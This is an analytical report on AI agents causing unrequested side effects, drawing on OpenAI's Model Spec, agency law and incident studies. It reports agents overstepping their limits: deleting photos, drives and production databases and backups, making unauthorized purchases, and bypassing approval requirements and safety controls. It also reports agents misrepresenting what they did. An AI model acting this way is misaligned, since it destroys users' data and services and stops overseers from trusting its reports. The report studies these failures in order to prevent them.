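The programmer who must choose between a new library and another team's test has probably not told the agent in advance how to decide, but AI developers give their models general rules in ordinary language that apply to any task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully do so.

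### What OpenAI tells its models

The version of October 27, 2025 gives an unrequested effect as one of its first examples of risk. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI attributes this to the model misunderstanding the task. It says the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate, to avoid this. OpenAI treats mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk, and lists controlling side effects among the ways to reduce it. It also wants models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

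OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

OpenAI has revised the rules twice since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a larger revision on October 29. This revision reorganized the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, and changed the guidance on "controlling and communicating side effects".

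Under these rules, a model should ask when the right action depends on an uncertain assumption, and it should tell people about side effects. The 2025 overview also calls for care before an irreversible action, but it doesn't explain which reversible changes the model should reverse afterward.

The advice about assumptions still gives sensible answers in the two opening examples. An agent standing outside an open front door can consider why its principal sent it to the shop. Whether they wanted milk or a newspaper, they would want the door closed, so the agent can close it without asking. Someone who asks an agent to save a vase from falling off a belt might want it for flowers or just want to avoid sweeping up the pieces, but either way they wouldn't want the agent to put it back on the belt.

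The answer is less obvious if the belt carries vases safely to a packing machine. The principal may have wanted the vase out of the way only while they wiped the belt, and would then want it back. If the agent doesn't know whether the belt ends at a packing machine or a hard floor, it should leave the vase beside the belt and ask, because it can return the vase later but can't undo a break. An agent that is unsure what to do can therefore consider which choice is easier to reverse.

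The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules tells the model to default to inaction when two of the most basic rules conflict. But inaction is not always the cautious choice, because an agent that has already stopped a booking service and then does nothing leaves the service down.

### Defaults that context can override

OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last. They are defaults that the context can override without anyone mentioning them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

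A default of this kind would suit offsetting. A model with a guideline to leave things as it found them would close the front door on its way to the shop, because nothing about the trip suggests that the principal wants the door open. A request to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt would implicitly override the guideline, so the model would not put the vase back. Unlike the exception in Weld and Etzioni's *restore* constraint, such a guideline can account for a purpose the user didn't state, provided the model recognizes it.

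### What an agent has authority to do

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has to deal with incomplete instructions too. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts its comparison with AI from *implied authority*, the principle that an agent has authority to do what it "reasonably understands" the task to need, as well as what the principal specifies.

If a principal asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a delivery company, the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the agent may reasonably pay $95 for a service it trusts more than a $75 alternative. If it spends $150, it has probably exceeded its authority and would owe the principal the extra $50.

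We can apply the same test to the door and the vase:

| Action | Does the task need it? | Would a reasonable agent think the principal wants it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the front door | Yes | Yes |
| Closing it afterward | No | Yes |
| Taking the vase off the belt | Yes | Yes |
| Putting it back | No | No |

The agent clearly has authority to open the door and move the vase. Its authority to reverse those changes is less clear, because it can reach the shop without closing the door and clear the belt without putting the vase back. If its authority covered only what was strictly necessary, it could not reverse either change. Closing the door is acceptable because any reasonable agent would expect the principal to want it closed.

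Implied authority also doesn't create a duty to clean up. An agent may be allowed to close a door without being obliged to. The *duty of loyalty*, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit throughout the relationship, comes closer to requiring cleanup. Riedl and Desai explain that this duty is supposed to spare the principal from listing everything the agent should and shouldn't do. Leaving the house open to strangers doesn't benefit the principal, so a loyal agent would close the door.

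An agent's legal authority depends on what it could reasonably understand at the time it acted, which suggests that undoing a change needs its own justification. An agent that was authorized to rename a shared folder last month isn't automatically authorized to restore the old name today.

Circumstances can also change what a familiar instruction implies. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that buys groceries, including eggs, and reasonably assumes it should get the best price. If bird flu makes eggs expensive, the agent has to decide whether its principal would rather pay more or go without.

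The legal remedy for exceeding authority is often money, as with the extra $50 for the mail. But a software agent has no money of its own and, unlike a human agent, faces no financial or criminal penalties. Someone else has to pay, and the prospect of paying can't deter the agent from exceeding its authority.

### Eggs, photographs and an outage

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that raise these questions. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Finding eggs doesn't require buying them, so a human agent would have had trouble claiming implied authority for the purchase. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report results would have returned a list instead.

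One of the recorded incidents resembles OpenAI's desktop example. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs reportedly disappeared. The user could not see which files the agent was removing. To tidy the desktop without guessing which files were worth keeping, the agent could have moved the doubtful ones into a new folder and listed them for the user.

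In another case, Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's cache, the temporary files that a program keeps to save time, but it deleted an entire section of the user's drive. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The user simply wanted everything back except the cache, but the agent had removed the means of restoring the other files.

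An agent can also plan to repair its damage and still cause harm in the meantime. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment the software ran in, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Recreating the environment would satisfy Weld and Etzioni's *restore* constraint, but their *dont-disturb* constraint would have forbidden the interruption.

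Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to this system, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. The agent's permissions therefore allowed more than anyone had meant to authorize for fixing a bug.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live production database after the company's founder had told it not to make any changes. The agent then reported that it had deleted the database without permission while that instruction was in force.

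That account matches the founder's complaint. The founder had repeatedly given the agent an explicit instruction, so it didn't need to infer an unstated wish. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others. A technical restriction on deleting the database could have protected it even if the agent misjudged the instruction.

In a case like this, the principal needs the data back, and an accurate confession doesn't restore it. An agent that correctly reports a deletion may still be wrong about whether the data can be recovered. To know, it has to find a usable backup and test the recovery. If it says recovery is impossible before checking, the principal might abandon data they could still retrieve.

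An agent can destroy backups along with the original data, as happened at PocketOS. A coding agent in the Cursor programming tool was working on a routine task in staging, a separate setup for testing software before release. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed destructive changes to the production system. Within about nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups, which are copies of whole storage volumes. Afterward, the agent admitted, "I violated every principle I was given."

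Again, the agent admitted only after the deletion that it had done wrong. A person had no realistic chance to intervene in nine seconds. An agent that relies on a backup should check before acting that the backup will survive the action.

### Collecting incidents and complaints

Two studies from late 2026 tried to classify such failures more systematically. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents. They identified 950 candidates, excluded 255 that didn't fit their definition, and sorted the remaining 695 into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type.

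The largest type was *boundary violation*, in which a system goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. It covered 261 incidents, including the purchase of eggs. In 44 incidents, permission granted for one purpose gradually extended to others, and 42 involved harm that the people affected could not effectively repair. These groups can overlap, so their counts can't be added to get a total.

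Boundary violation is also a broader category than unrequested side effects of an agent's actions. It includes a case in which an Asian student asked an image program for a more professional photograph and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In 170 of the 261 cases, a person was involved at each step. The other 91 involved more autonomous systems, which are closer to the agents in this report.

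For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched for user complaints in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to do a task as the user expected. The researchers divided the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories.

The categories most relevant to unrequested effects are:

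| Category | Meaning | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Doing work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Taking a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Security circumvention | Bypassing a safety control to continue | 88 | 1.3% |
| Over-escalation | Asking when the agent should have continued | 81 | 1.2% |
| Role boundary violation | Making changes when asked only for advice, for example | 52 | 0.8% |

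False reports were another common complaint. In 679 instances, or 10.3%, an agent misrepresented what it had done. Another 213 involved false statements about the state of the computer, such as saying a service was running when it wasn't. This would be a serious problem for offsetting, because a programmer who reads that the agent has restarted the booking service may see no reason to check.

Neither classification has a separate category for failing to clean up or for undoing something the user wanted. If an agent left the booking service stopped, Mittal and colleagues might classify this as stopping before the task was complete or as departing from the expected procedure. Someone interested in offsetting would have to reclassify the original posts.

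### How users repaired the damage

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who regularly delegated tasks to agents. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and described how they had responded or would respond.

One participant inspected all the changes an agent had made, discarded them, and redid the intended fix by hand. Discarding everything removed the unwanted changes but also undid the task, much like rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back. Discarding everything is reasonable when checking each change would take longer than redoing the work. If the agent had kept its intended fix separate from its other changes, the participant could have reversed only the unwanted ones more easily.

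That participant also began to state limits more explicitly and to inspect changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. The researchers recommend giving users independent evidence of what happened, such as screenshots or short recordings. For the booking service, the programmer could see a successful response from the service instead of the agent's claim that it was running.

The participant had to redo the fix but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate similar work again. A severity rating therefore may not measure how much work a failure creates for the principal.

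Survey participants also rated the severity of unnecessary requests for permission, giving them an average of about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, significantly lower than the other failures. Acting without permission was among the failures they considered relatively serious and hard to notice. This supports asking when an agent is unsure about a consequential change. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they judged individual scenarios. Someone who had to answer dozens of such questions a day might be less tolerant.

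### Why these numbers are not failure rates

Neither collection can show how often agents overstep, because neither includes the number of tasks that agents attempted. The 498 instances of scope expansion are 7.5% of the failures the researchers found on Reddit. They would be 5% of tasks if users had delegated 10,000, but only 0.05% if users had delegated a million. We would also need to know what share of failures people noticed and reported.

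People are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual experiences, and most of the posts came from communities interested in programming or running language models. The program that classified the posts was also checked against 95 posts that people had labeled. It found only about 66% of the failures they had marked, though when it identified a failure it was right about 95% of the time, averaged across categories.

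The public incident repositories may overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and incidents reported in English, and they rarely include failures that an organization caught internally. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in their study. If that proportion holds for the rest, they missed about 230 relevant incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, which supports their list of failure types but not using it to estimate how often failures occur.

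Within the collection, boundary violations made up about 38% of incidents at both lower and higher levels of autonomy. We can't conclude from this that autonomy has no effect on overstepping, because journalists may report different kinds of failure for different systems. The incidents at higher levels of autonomy are also mostly more recent, so changes in the technology could affect the comparison.

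The survey avoids some of these problems by showing people concrete examples. Before seeing any, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific experience that counted as a delegation failure. After they read the scenarios, every category was familiar to at least some participants from their own use. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it.

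Five of the 17 participants who rated security circumvention said it had happened to them, but this doesn't show how often it happened. Someone who had seen it once in a thousand tasks would give the same answer as someone who saw it every week. The participants also used agents frequently, so they don't represent everyone who might use one.

Successful offsetting is even less likely to appear in these records. If an agent stops a service for an upgrade and restarts it afterwards without inconveniencing anyone, nobody has a reason to report it. To find out how often agents do this correctly, researchers would need records of ordinary tasks, including the temporary changes agents made and reversed.
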